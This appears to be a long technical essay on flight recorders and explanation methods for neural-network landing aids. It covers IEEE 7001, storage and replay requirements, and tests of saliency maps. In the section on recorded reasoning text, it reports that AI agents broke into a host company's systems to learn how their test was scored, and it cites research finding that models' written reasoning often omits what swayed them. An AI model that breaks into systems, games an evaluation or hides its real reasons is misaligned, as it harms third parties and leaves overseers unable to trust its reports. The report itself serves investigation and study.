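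| 2 | A dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The pictures, the pilot's switching of the aid on or off, and its commands to the autopilot |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry standard, plus high-level decisions | The position estimates as well, in a format that any investigation authority could read |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well | Why the estimate moved to eight metres right |
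| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log | A program that shows each picture beside its estimate |

A landing aid whose recorder met EXP-09 would probably reach level 2. It could easily log its estimates, but level 3 also requires an established standard for the log. Flight recorders have such standards for measurements like airspeed and heading, and somebody would probably have to extend them to a network's pictures and estimates. The aid cannot reach level 4 for now, because the network does not produce a reason with its estimate. Because the levels are cumulative, a supplier that gave investigators an excellent replay program would get no credit for it under level 5.

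Uber's test car in Tempe would also reach only level 2, because its log was in the company's own format, even though it included object classes, predicted paths and planned manoeuvres. The scale therefore ranks logs partly by whether outsiders can read them. This is reasonable, since the NTSB had to rely on Uber and Tesla for their data, but a level 2 record may still be more useful to an investigator than a level 3 record of a simpler machine.

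In their worked example, Winfield and colleagues choose level 3 for a hospital cleaning robot. They write that levels 4 and 5 are not essential because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a learned landing aid ought to reach levels 4 and 5, but it fails to meet level 4.

The standard has two limitations for investigators. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so a landing aid with a good pilot's manual and no recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues accept that simply claiming compliance would be misleading, and want manufacturers to state the level for each group. The investigators' scale also leaves out the training data, which the NTSB would have needed to explain the misclassification in Tempe. An air accident investigator would have to get that data from the manufacturer's certification file.

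### Objections to the recorder

The most practical objection is that manufacturers may control the data. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues concede that, after an accident with a home robot today, the family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for access. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* makes a similar complaint about driverless cars, whose makers often shared recorder data only voluntarily. Their answer is a common standard that would let any investigator read the data. Annex 13 makes access less of a problem in aviation, but investigators still need the manufacturer to have stored the data, and a way to read it without the manufacturer's software.

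Ownership also raises privacy concerns, since a recorder with cameras and microphones records people who never agreed to it. The makers of the imagined cleaning robot address this by recording no personal data. IEEE's newer recorder standard for cars, 1616.1, includes a lockout device on the connector to limit access, according to IEEE Spectrum, the association's magazine.

Manufacturers may also fear that a detailed record will be used against them in court. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues reply that safety investigations are separate from blame, and that aviation investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety. But the separation is incomplete, since European law lets an authority release even cockpit recordings in some cases. Winfield and Jirotka's proposal adds to the worry by presenting the recorder as essential to "establishing accountability and responsibility", as does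 the scale for lawyers in IEEE 7001. A better reply is that a record can also help a manufacturer. In the invented investigation, the log showed that the robot had kept losing its connection to the home's hub, so the investigators could attribute the missed alarm partly to the home's equipment.

The most important objection for learned functions is that a network has no ready-made reason to log. The wheeled robot can log "Obstacle detected" because a programmer wrote a rule about obstacles. The landing aid's network turns a picture into "eight metres right" without any such rule. Winfield, Booth and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are hard to explain, and ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but not understand its behaviour. They reply that an assessment is still worthwhile because it shows where transparency is lacking. That is a fair answer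 for a buyer or certifier, who can act on a low score, but it does not help an investigator after the crash.

A designer could fill the reason field by adding software that generates an explanation. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues (2024) note that AI reasoning already lets robots produce detailed accounts of their own behaviour. Members of the IEEE working group worried that such interpretations could introduce errors or bias into the record. An investigator would have to treat a generated explanation like a witness statement, and a fluent but wrong one could misdirect the inquiry. It is safer to record the inputs, the outputs and the network's version, and to look for the reason afterwards through replay and counterfactual tests. An empty reason field, which the draft standard permits, would then be the accurate entry for a neural network.

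### Adoption by 2026

No aviation authority or aircraft manufacturer appears to have announced adopting the ethical black box or IEEE 7001. The closest either has come to a manufacturer's product is the exoskeleton that Tribonix, a small company, made and lent to the project. The recorder was a prototype that sent its data to a laptop by Bluetooth.

Neither document seems to have developed much since publication. The RoboTIPS list includes no later draft of the recorder standard. Winfield, Booth and colleagues hoped that IEEE 7001 would lead to more precise versions for particular fields, such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare, but IEEE's page on the standard lists no active projects from the working group. The group's parent committee deals with intelligent transportation systems, and its co-sponsor is IEEE's robotics society, so aircraft makers had no obvious reason to follow its work.

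Aviation is more likely to get a common format from its own regulators and standards bodies. EASA already expects manufacturers to supply tools for reading their recordings, and the SAE and EUROCAE committee is still working on its standard for learned systems. If either specified how to store a network's inputs and estimates, a landing aid could reach level 3 even if its manufacturer did not know about IEEE 7001.

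## What a flight recorder would have to store for a neural network

A recorder for a learned function could save everything the network computes, or only what investigators would need to compute it again. The second record is far smaller, but still large for a flight recorder. Suppose the camera of the imagined landing aid takes ten colour pictures a second, each 1920 by 1080 pixels. Each pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so the camera produces 62 megabytes a second. A conventional flight data recorder that saves 1,024 twelve-bit words a second stores about 1.5 kilobytes in that time, so it would need more than eleven hours to store one second of the camera's output.

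The network's internal state is even larger. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, computes about 11 million values in its main layers for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. At two bytes per value, they take up 22 megabytes, roughly 150 times the size of the picture. The layers repeat the same calculation across the picture, so a full camera picture would produce about 41 times as many values.

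The figures below are arithmetic from these assumptions, not measurements.

| What the recorder keeps | Each second | In 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional flight data | 1.5 kilobytes | 138 megabytes |
| Raw camera pictures | 62 megabytes | 5.6 terabytes |
| The same pictures as ordinary compressed video, at 5 megabits a second | 0.6 megabytes | 56 gigabytes |
| Internal state of ResNet-50, small pictures | 220 megabytes | 20 terabytes |
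| Internal state of ResNet-50, full camera pictures | 9 gigabytes | about 800 terabytes |

Ordinary video compression makes the pictures about a hundred times smaller by discarding detail that viewers won't miss but a network may respond to. Lossless compression, which restores every pixel exactly, might only halve their size. The internal state also compresses fairly well, because a unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If half the values were zero, the recorder could use one bit per value to mark the zeros and store only the nonzero values. That would cut the average from 16 bits per value to 9, but the smaller ResNet-50 record would still take about 11 terabytes.

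Acron Aviation's data sheet *SRVIVR25* describes a current recorder that holds at least 140 hours of flight data at 2,048 words a second, or about 1.5 gigabytes. Raw video would fill that space in 25 seconds. A manufacturer could build a bigger recorder, since ordinary computers can hold several terabytes, but all the memory would have to fit inside the armour and insulation that protect it in a crash. The landing aid would not run all day, and if it worked for the last five minutes of each approach, ten landings would produce a little under 200 gigabytes of raw video.

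### Why recorders keep 25 hours

In the US, *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024) requires the flight data recorders of airline aircraft to keep 25 hours of data. Cockpit voice recorders had to keep only two hours, but in February 2026 the FAA raised the minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft. Europe had already done this for aircraft over 27 tonnes built since 2021. The FAA's reasons, given in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), also apply to learned functions.

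In July 2017, an Air Canada A320 lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the parallel runway. It descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft before it began to climb. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious this was, the voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 with overwritten recordings, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations affected by the same problem. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the loss of cockpit audio from Alaska Airlines flight 1282 prompted an FAA safety alert in July 2026 on preserving recordings.

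The 25-hour recordings will spread slowly. Large airliners built since May 2025 need them, but the deadline is February 2027 for some heavy business jets, according to the FAA's *InFO 26013* (2026), and 2029 for lighter aircraft. The FAA declined to require them on existing aircraft, pointing out that a 2024 law already does so with a six-year timetable, according to FlightGlobal's *US FAA finalises 25h CVR mandate with later deadline for smaller aircraft* (2026). Cost was a small obstacle for new aircraft, since the FAA estimated that a 25-hour voice recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one.

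A landing aid would also produce near misses. If its estimate jumped at 300 feet and the pilot corrected it in time, the crew might not report it until the next day. By then, a recorder with room for only one flight would have overwritten the pictures, which are the best evidence of a fault that has not yet caused an accident.

A designer could save memory by keeping full pictures only around suspicious moments, such as a jump in the estimate, a warning or a takeover by the pilot. This would have kept the pictures from the imagined landing, but it would miss a smooth drift away from the centreline that neither the pilot nor a monitor noticed. The recorder should therefore also keep every picture from the latest few approaches.

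### Recomputing the internal state

Investigators don't need a record of the network's internal state if they can recompute it. For a network without memory, the picture and the weights are enough to do so, as the section on EASA's guidance showed. The computer must also be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical results. The recorder can then store a 6.2-megabyte picture instead of 0.9 gigabytes of internal state without losing any information.

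*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) proposes that AI systems in general should be able to "record and faithfully replay" the computations behind a decision, so that people can rerun it on altered inputs and find out which features caused it. For example, if a video security system raised a false alarm, an engineer could mask parts of the video to see what weakened the alarm, or search for similar recordings that had led to similar decisions. The paper is a research agenda, so it offers no evidence of how well this works.

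For the landing aid, replay would need these items:

| Item in the record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The exact picture the network received | A similar picture may not reproduce the error |
| The version of the weights and the software | The supplier may have issued an update since the accident |
| The settings that prepared the picture, such as cropping, resizing and brightness correction | The network never saw the picture as the camera took it |
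| The settings applied to the estimate, such as smoothing and limits | The autopilot may have received a different number from the one the network produced |
| The network's own estimate for each picture | Without it, nobody can check that the replay is correct |
| The time and order in which the network processed the pictures | The computer may have skipped or delayed some |

To identify the version of the network, the recorder could store a cryptographic hash, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. But the hash is useless if the supplier has deleted that version. ResNet-50's weights take up about 100 megabytes, less space than 25 hours of ordinary flight data, so the recorder might as well store the weights themselves.

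As EASA's rule on recording (EXP-09) already implies, a function with memory needs either an unbroken record of its inputs or saved copies of its state. How much a gap matters depends on how the function forgets. Suppose ordinary software smooths the network's estimates, y, into a steadier position, s:

sₜ = 0.9 sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 yₜ

If the smoothed position was eight metres when the surviving record began and an investigator starts the replay from zero, the replay is initially off by eight metres. The error shrinks by a tenth with each picture, to 2.8 metres after one second and four centimetres after five, so the investigator could ignore the first few seconds.

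A learned memory doesn't have to fade over time. A network might select one of two parallel runways early in the approach and keep that choice in its state until touchdown. A replay that started halfway through the approach, without that state, could follow the other runway. Saving the state once a second would prevent this. If the state consisted of 512 four-byte values, the recording would grow by about 2 kilobytes a second, roughly as much as ordinary flight data.

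Replay also stops being valid soon after investigators change the pictures, within a fraction of a second of the first command that differs from the recorded one. If they hide the strip of repaired asphalt and the estimate stays near the centreline, the autopilot would not have banked left, and the camera would have seen a different view from the next moment on. To continue, investigators need a simulator that can draw the runway as the camera would have seen it. The BEA's simulation of Air France 447 reached its limit later, when the aircraft left the range covered by its test flights.

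### What can spoil a replay

Computers round. A common number format in neural networks keeps about seven significant digits, so the order in which a machine adds numbers can affect the total:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the machine rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000 before the last addition. Graphics processors, which run many neural networks, divide long sums among many small processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The results usually differ only in the last digits, and the difference between an estimate of 8.000001 metres and one of 8.000002 rarely matters. It can matter when a value is close to a threshold, since a confidence of 0.8999999 might set off a warning that 0.9000001 would not. In a network with memory, small differences can also grow.

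Designers can keep the order of addition from changing a network's output by using whole numbers, or by fixing the order, which slows the network somewhat. Investigators would also do best to replay the pictures on a spare computer of the same model as the aircraft's, because engineers often simplify a network when they move it to the aircraft.

If the network receives the raw picture but the recorder saves a version with lossy compression, a replay will not use the network's original input. Engineers could instead compress each picture first and give the network the decompressed version, so that the network and the recorder use identical data. They would then have to train and test the network on such pictures, and the extra step would slightly delay every estimate.

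Timing is harder to reproduce. A busy computer may drop a picture, or combine it with an altitude reading from a moment earlier or later. On Qantas 72, two channels of the same computer briefly disagreed because they had sampled the same readings at slightly different times. A similar problem occurs with the Robot Operating System, open-source software that can save and replay the messages between a robot's components. The components may process the replayed messages in a slightly different order on each run. A recorder therefore has to log which inputs each calculation used, not just when the inputs arrived.

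Some functions also use random numbers on purpose. One way to estimate a network's confidence is to run it several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measure how much the outputs vary. The recorder must then store the number that started the random sequence.

A failed replay can still be useful evidence. If the network gives the correct position on the ground but the recorder shows that its in-flight output was eight metres right, investigators should check the computer or the recording before they suspect the weights. An atmospheric particle striking a chip, which the ATSB could neither confirm nor rule out on Qantas 72, could cause this mismatch.

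Few prototypes have been published. The ethical black box stores a robot's sensor readings and decisions. No aircraft or drone manufacturer appears to have described a recorder that saves a neural network's internal state. Uber's playback of its data for the NTSB after the Tempe crash was probably the closest thing to a replay in a real investigation, but Uber controlled the playback.

### Crash survival and transmission

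Flight recorders have to survive conditions that destroy ordinary memory. Acron Aviation rates its recorder for an impact of 3,400 g, the pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres, and an hour of fire at 1,100 °C. NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* lists only half an hour at that temperature, perhaps because it describes older equipment. The current industry specification, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Specification for Crash Protected Airborne Recorder Systems* (2023), covers flight data, cockpit audio, images and data-link messages. A landing aid's pictures might count as images, but they would need much more memory than the rest.

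Current rules also set how often a recorder samples each measurement. For aircraft built since 2023, EASA expects a reading of the pilots' controls and the main control surfaces at least every eighth of a second, and of latitude and longitude every second. Sampling is a sensible way to save storage when recording an aircraft's position, which changes smoothly, but replaying a neural network's computation requires every picture the network used.

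After Air France 447, the BEA asked regulators to consider recording the air data from all the sources that the aircraft's systems used. EASA considered the request met by a specification under which recorders store the airspeed, altitude, pitch and roll shown on each pilot's display. These recordings show what the pilots saw, but to investigate a learned function, investigators need the data that the system itself received, as the BEA had asked.

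Transmitting data during the flight would help if the recorder were lost. *Scenario-based study of legal aspects* (de Courville, Foreman and Girault, 2022), a report for EASA, states that ICAO requires some large passenger aircraft to have a way of recovering recorder data "in a timely manner". The rule covers types whose makers applied for certification from 2021 onwards. A draft ICAO manual interpreted "timely" as within days. The aircraft could send data throughout the flight, or only after software detected signs of distress. Claude Pichavant, an Airbus communications expert, says in CORDIS's *Airplane mode* that airliners could stream their data constantly, and that airlines choose a recovery method when they buy new aircraft.

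Transmitting raw pictures from the landing aid would take a link of about 500 megabits a second, compared with 12 kilobits for ordinary flight data. Ten pairs of estimates and confidence values a second, at four bytes a number, would take only 80 bytes a second. It would make sense to transmit those values and keep the pictures in the crash-protected memory. Accidents involving a landing aid happen at or near runways, where search teams can usually find the recorder, so transmission matters more for functions used over the sea, such as a traffic detector.

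Transmitting the data creates new copies. De Courville and colleagues note that service providers would hold these copies, possibly in countries not involved in the investigation. A picture of a runway may not need much protection, but cockpit sound does, and a case in May 2026 showed how hard it is to tell which data contain cockpit sound.

### Cockpit sound in a published picture

UPS flight 2976 crashed on 4 November 2025 after an engine separated during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, killing the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. NTSB investigators couldn't identify a high-pitched ringing on the cockpit voice recording. According to Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF*, engineers recorded sounds in another aircraft of the same type, an MD-11, and compared them with the accident recording using spectrograms, which are pictures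 of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The NTSB put the spectrograms in its public docket, an online file of evidence, for a hearing on 19 and 20 May.

Federal law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio. Congress passed the ban after the release of a recording from a 1988 Delta accident, in which the crew joked shortly before take-off, according to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. Scott Manley, an engineer who makes aviation videos, wrote on social media that the spectrograms of a cockpit recording might amount to a release. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and said he knew nothing about audio, used AI coding tools to turn the spectrograms back into sound in about ten minutes. He kept the result private, but other people posted theirs. The clip covered the last 30 seconds of the flight, according to Skores (2026),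 *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*.

The NTSB responded by taking its entire docket system offline while it examined "the scope of the issue", according to a statement quoted in *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* (Ryan, 2026). This removed access to evidence from thousands of investigations. Within about a week the agency had restored most of it, but 41 dockets were still under review.

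Engineers have known how to recreate audio from a spectrogram since at least 1984, when the Griffin-Lim algorithm appeared, although an NTSB spokesperson told Skores that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture." AI tools mainly made the method available to people who had never heard of it. A spectrogram leaves out the phase of each sound wave, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle at a given moment. The algorithm starts with guessed phases and turns the picture into sound. It then calculates the phases of that sound, combines them with the strengths in the original picture, and repeats until the result settles. This works because neighbouring columns of a spectrogram usually cover overlapping stretches of sound, which rules out most combinations of phases.

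A network's internal state can be used to work out its input in a similar way. The first section described a unit that subtracts the brightness of one point from that of its neighbour. Suppose a layer contains that unit, a second that subtracts in the opposite order, and a third that adds the two points. For white paint at 200 beside asphalt at 50, their outputs are 150, 0 and 250. Anyone who knows the weights can work backwards from these outputs. The difference is 150 and the sum is 250, so the points must be 200 and 50.

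Deeper layers discard more of the input image, but not all of it. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained a second network to rebuild pictures from the values inside an image-recognition network, and recovered colours and rough outlines even from the highest layers (*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*).

This hardly matters for the landing aid, because its camera looks at a runway. It would matter for a network that watched the pilots' eyes for signs of fatigue or listened to the cockpit for unusual noises. Networks that process sound often take a spectrogram as their input, so the data stored from a listening network could include the same kind of picture that the NTSB published by mistake. An investigation authority should therefore protect stored internal values as it would the sound or images they came from, unless tests have shown that nobody can reconstruct the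 original.

The existing rules cover recordings but barely address data calculated from them. Outside an official investigation, EASA lets an operator use cockpit audio only to check that the recorder works or, under a set procedure and with the consent of the crew members concerned, to improve safety. Flight data are less protected, and operators may use them for other purposes once nobody can identify the crew. A manufacturer that classified a network's internal values as flight data would put them under the weaker rule.

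Several pilot associations have already objected to the 25-hour voice recorder on privacy grounds, and the FAA replied that the safety benefit "outweighs the potential privacy concerns". The NTSB has long asked for cockpit image recorders too, but the FAA has not required them, citing privacy among other concerns, according to the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*. An advisory committee also considered them in the FAA's *Investigative Technologies final report*. Replay reduces the privacy problem a little, since the recorder then holds only one sensitive item, the input. But outside experts would need both that input and the network's weights to check a finding about it. If the authority withholds the input and the supplier withholds the weights, the experts will have to take the finding on trust.

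### Recorded reasoning text

Many large language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, and this text takes up very little memory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used such records to examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and published its findings that August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test they were taking was scored, not to steal its answers. The landing aid's network produces only a number, so its output could not provide such evidence of purpose.

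A language model's written reasoning may leave out what decided the outcome. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. An investigator with a complete record of the inputs could run the same check on a language model in an aircraft by removing one message or sensor reading and replaying the decision. Because these models usually choose their words partly at random, the investigator would need many replays with and without the item to tell whether it made a difference.

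## Attribution methods under test

If the recorder on the imagined landing aid worked, investigators would have the exact picture, the weights and a computer that reproduces the estimate of eight metres right. They would want to know which part of the picture produced that estimate. Attribution methods, such as the saliency maps that EASA suggests, produce scores with little computation, but the scores may not describe the network correctly. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2018.

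### Four ways of scoring an input

The simplest score is the gradient, or slope, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Software that trains networks already computes slopes for the weights, and it can also compute them for every point of a picture in one pass. Engineers display the sizes of these slopes as an image called a gradient saliency map. Because a slope describes only tiny changes, it can miss the cause of a large one. If a dark repair has already shifted the estimate as far as it can, making the repair slightly darker barely changes the estimate, so the slope is close to zero even though the repair caused the shift.

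Integrated gradients avoids this problem by collecting slopes along a path. The engineer chooses a baseline, a reference picture that stands for the absence of the features in the real one and is often completely black. The method blends the baseline gradually into the real picture, averages the slopes it meets on the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

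Here f is the network, x the real picture, b the baseline and i one point in the picture. α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all real picture). The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the network's outputs for the real picture and the baseline.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and measures how much the output changes at each switch. Each input's score is the average change it causes over every possible order of switching, and these scores also add up to the total difference in output. SHAP usually draws its baseline from the training data instead of using a single picture. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations of switched and unswitched inputs, but a picture has far too many to try, so the software hides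 blocks of pixels and samples some of the combinations.

In occlusion, the engineer covers part of the picture with a grey square, a blur or the background colour, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. This is a real experiment on the network, but the picture is artificial, so the network may be reacting to the covering itself rather than to the loss of what it hides.

### One error, several correct scores

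These methods can give different scores for the same output without any mistake in the calculations. Suppose a toy landing aid makes an error, in metres, equal to the wetness of the runway times the darkness of a repair:

f = x₁ × x₂

On the accident approach, the wetness is 2 and the darkness is 3, so the error is 6 metres.

| Method | Wetness | Darkness | What the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
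| Gradient | 3 | 2 | How many metres does the error grow per unit of a tiny increase in this input? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | How much of the 6 metres builds up through this input as both rise together from zero? |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | The same, starting from a slightly wet runway with no repair |
| Occlusion, setting the input to zero | 6 | 6 | How much of the error disappears without this input? |

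The path from the baseline (0, 0) to the real values is (2α, 3α). The slope for wetness is the current darkness, 3α, which averages 1.5 along the path. Multiplying this by the change in wetness, 2, gives a score of 3. The slope for darkness is the current wetness, 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying this by the change in darkness, 3, also gives a score of 3. The path from (1, 0) is (1 + α, 3α). The average slope for wetness is still 1.5, but wetness now changes by only 1, so its score is 1.5. The average slope for darkness is now 1.5 and darkness still changes by 3, so its score is 4.5.

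SHAP gives the same numbers as integrated gradients here, though the two often differ on larger functions. Starting from (1, 0), changing wetness first adds nothing, because there is no repair yet, and the repair then adds all 6 metres. Changing the repair first adds 3 metres, and wetness then adds the other 3. The averages over the two orders are 1.5 metres for wetness and 4.5 metres for the repair.

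An investigator deciding whether the repair contributed to the accident needs the occlusion score. The repair and the water each score 6 metres, because removing either one would have eliminated the 6-metre error. The scores correctly add up to 12 metres, since the error occurred only because both conditions were present. An investigator who took the 3 metres from integrated gradients as the effect of the repair would wrongly report that smooth asphalt would have halved the error rather than removed it.

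The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. Both baselines have an error of zero, but moving from one to the other raises the repair's share from half to three quarters. No calculation can settle which is right, so the investigator has to decide which runway to compare with the real one. Occlusion has the same problem, because replacing the wetness of 2 with 1 instead of 0 removes only 3 metres of the error. In an accident investigation, the most useful comparison is usually the same runway without the suspected cause. A black image is less useful because it doesn't represent a runway.

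### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A map could also be wrong in a more basic way, by having little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this that does not require knowing the correct map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and redrew the map after each step. A random network has learned nothing, so a map of what the network learned ought to change.

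The researchers ran the test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and also on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient map changed, as did the map from Grad-CAM, which scores broad regions of a picture using one of the network's later layers. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers scrambled.

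Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird, and somebody looking at it would probably have accepted it. But the map also records whether each point pushed the score up or down. When the researchers took those signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the last layers.

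In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted believable parts of each digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness, and found them strikingly similar. Some methods multiply the slope by the input, so a black background always scores zero and the object's shape stands out. In the landing aid's picture, the sharpest edges are the painted lines and the border of the repair. An investigator who already suspected the repair could find it outlined on the map even if the network had not used it.

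Defenders of the methods replied that the result depended on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports experiments with pictures that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambled weights. Integrated gradients was one of these methods, and its correlation with the original map fell close to zero after the first step.

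These replies are convincing about integrated gradients, but less so about guided backpropagation. The two-object test shows that guided backpropagation can pick out the relevant object when the two are separate. A runway picture is harder, because the repair may lie across the painted line and water may cover both.

Researchers have since adopted the check as a routine step. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, the same type of task as spotting other aircraft. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low similarity between a new model's maps before and after scrambling, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion goes too far. The check can rule out a method but cannot show that it is right, because a map can depend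 on the network's weights and still describe the network badly.

### Six methods, one prediction

The toy landing aid's most important input depends on the attribution method and its starting point. The gradient puts wetness first, integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives a tie, and integrated gradients from (1, 0) puts the repair first. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One had seen a method treat a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan while another treated it as a reason not to.

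The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods included the gradient, integrated gradients, a version of SHAP, and LIME, the best-known form of the local approximation described in the section on EASA's guidance. Another was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. For each pair of methods, the researchers measured whether the most important inputs were the same, in the same order and with the same sign.

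The methods agreed poorly on text. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On a network that predicted criminal risk from only seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For photographs, agreement depended on how the methods divided up the picture. The rankings from LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single points, were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

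This suggests that investigators should score objects, such as a line or a repair, rather than single points. It doesn't show that the region scores were right, because LIME and SHAP work in similar ways and could make the same errors. Krishna and colleagues measured only agreement, and some of the disagreement they found must come from methods that correctly measure different things.

When the researchers showed about two dozen practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction, the practitioners said in 68 per cent of their answers that the two mostly or completely disagreed. When asked how they would resolve such disagreements, in 86 per cent of responses they gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no rule. In an investigation, the airline and the manufacturer could each present a properly calculated map that favoured its own case. An authority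 could reduce this risk by choosing its method and baseline before anybody sees the results.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that attribution methods agree, and letting engineers adjust the amount of disagreement. This might give investigators clearer maps of future systems. But if engineers train a network to make two methods agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

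### Testing claims about agents that act

The networks in these tests sorted pictures, words or people into classes. A game-playing agent is closer to an autopilot, because its network turns a stream of pictures into actions, and each action changes the next picture. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain such agents. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on the maps, all in 11 of the papers. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

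The team tested claims of this kind with counterfactual experiments on agents trained to play two Atari games. They used a version of the games that let them change the game state, such as an object's position, rather than only the colour of pixels on the screen. The network therefore always received a picture that the game could have produced, which covering part of the screen with a grey patch does not guarantee.

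In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The maps highlighted the gap when the agent opened one in the wall, and a popular explanation was that agents learn to aim through such gaps. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the gap sideways and by mirroring the whole scene. If the agent had learned about gaps in general, the maps should have highlighted the new gap in much the same way. They did not, so the gap's location mattered more than its presence.

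Amidar is a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The maps often highlighted the on-screen score as strongly as the player's own figure, so the researchers changed the score in four ways and ran 50 games for each. Every change reduced the agent's performance at some point, usually because the agent died early, but by varying amounts. The highlighting of the score stayed almost the same. Changes in highlighting and changes in performance had a correlation of 0.04 to 0.27. The maps were useful for identifying the score as something to test, but not for predicting how much a false score would harm performance.

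In the same game, people watching the maps thought enemies lit up more when they were close to the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the measured relationship between distance and brightness was weak and varied between enemies. When the team moved the enemies nearer and farther away, their brightness barely changed.

The study covered only two simple games and one type of agent. Its Breakout result does not prove that the original map was wrong. The agent may have learned to respond to a gap on one side of the wall but not to gaps elsewhere. If so, the map was accurate for its own frame, and people were wrong to draw a general explanation from it. Investigators could make the same mistake by warning every operator about repairs based on one map.

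Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not for explaining. An investigator would therefore use a map to choose which objects to change in the next experiment.

### Cues that nobody suspected

Exploring works only if the map draws attention to something the investigator had not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately training faulty networks. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training picture of one class. A network counted as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures made it choose that class more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for a normal network.

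The researchers scored the similarity of maps from 0 to 1, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a picture with the tag, against a perfect map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
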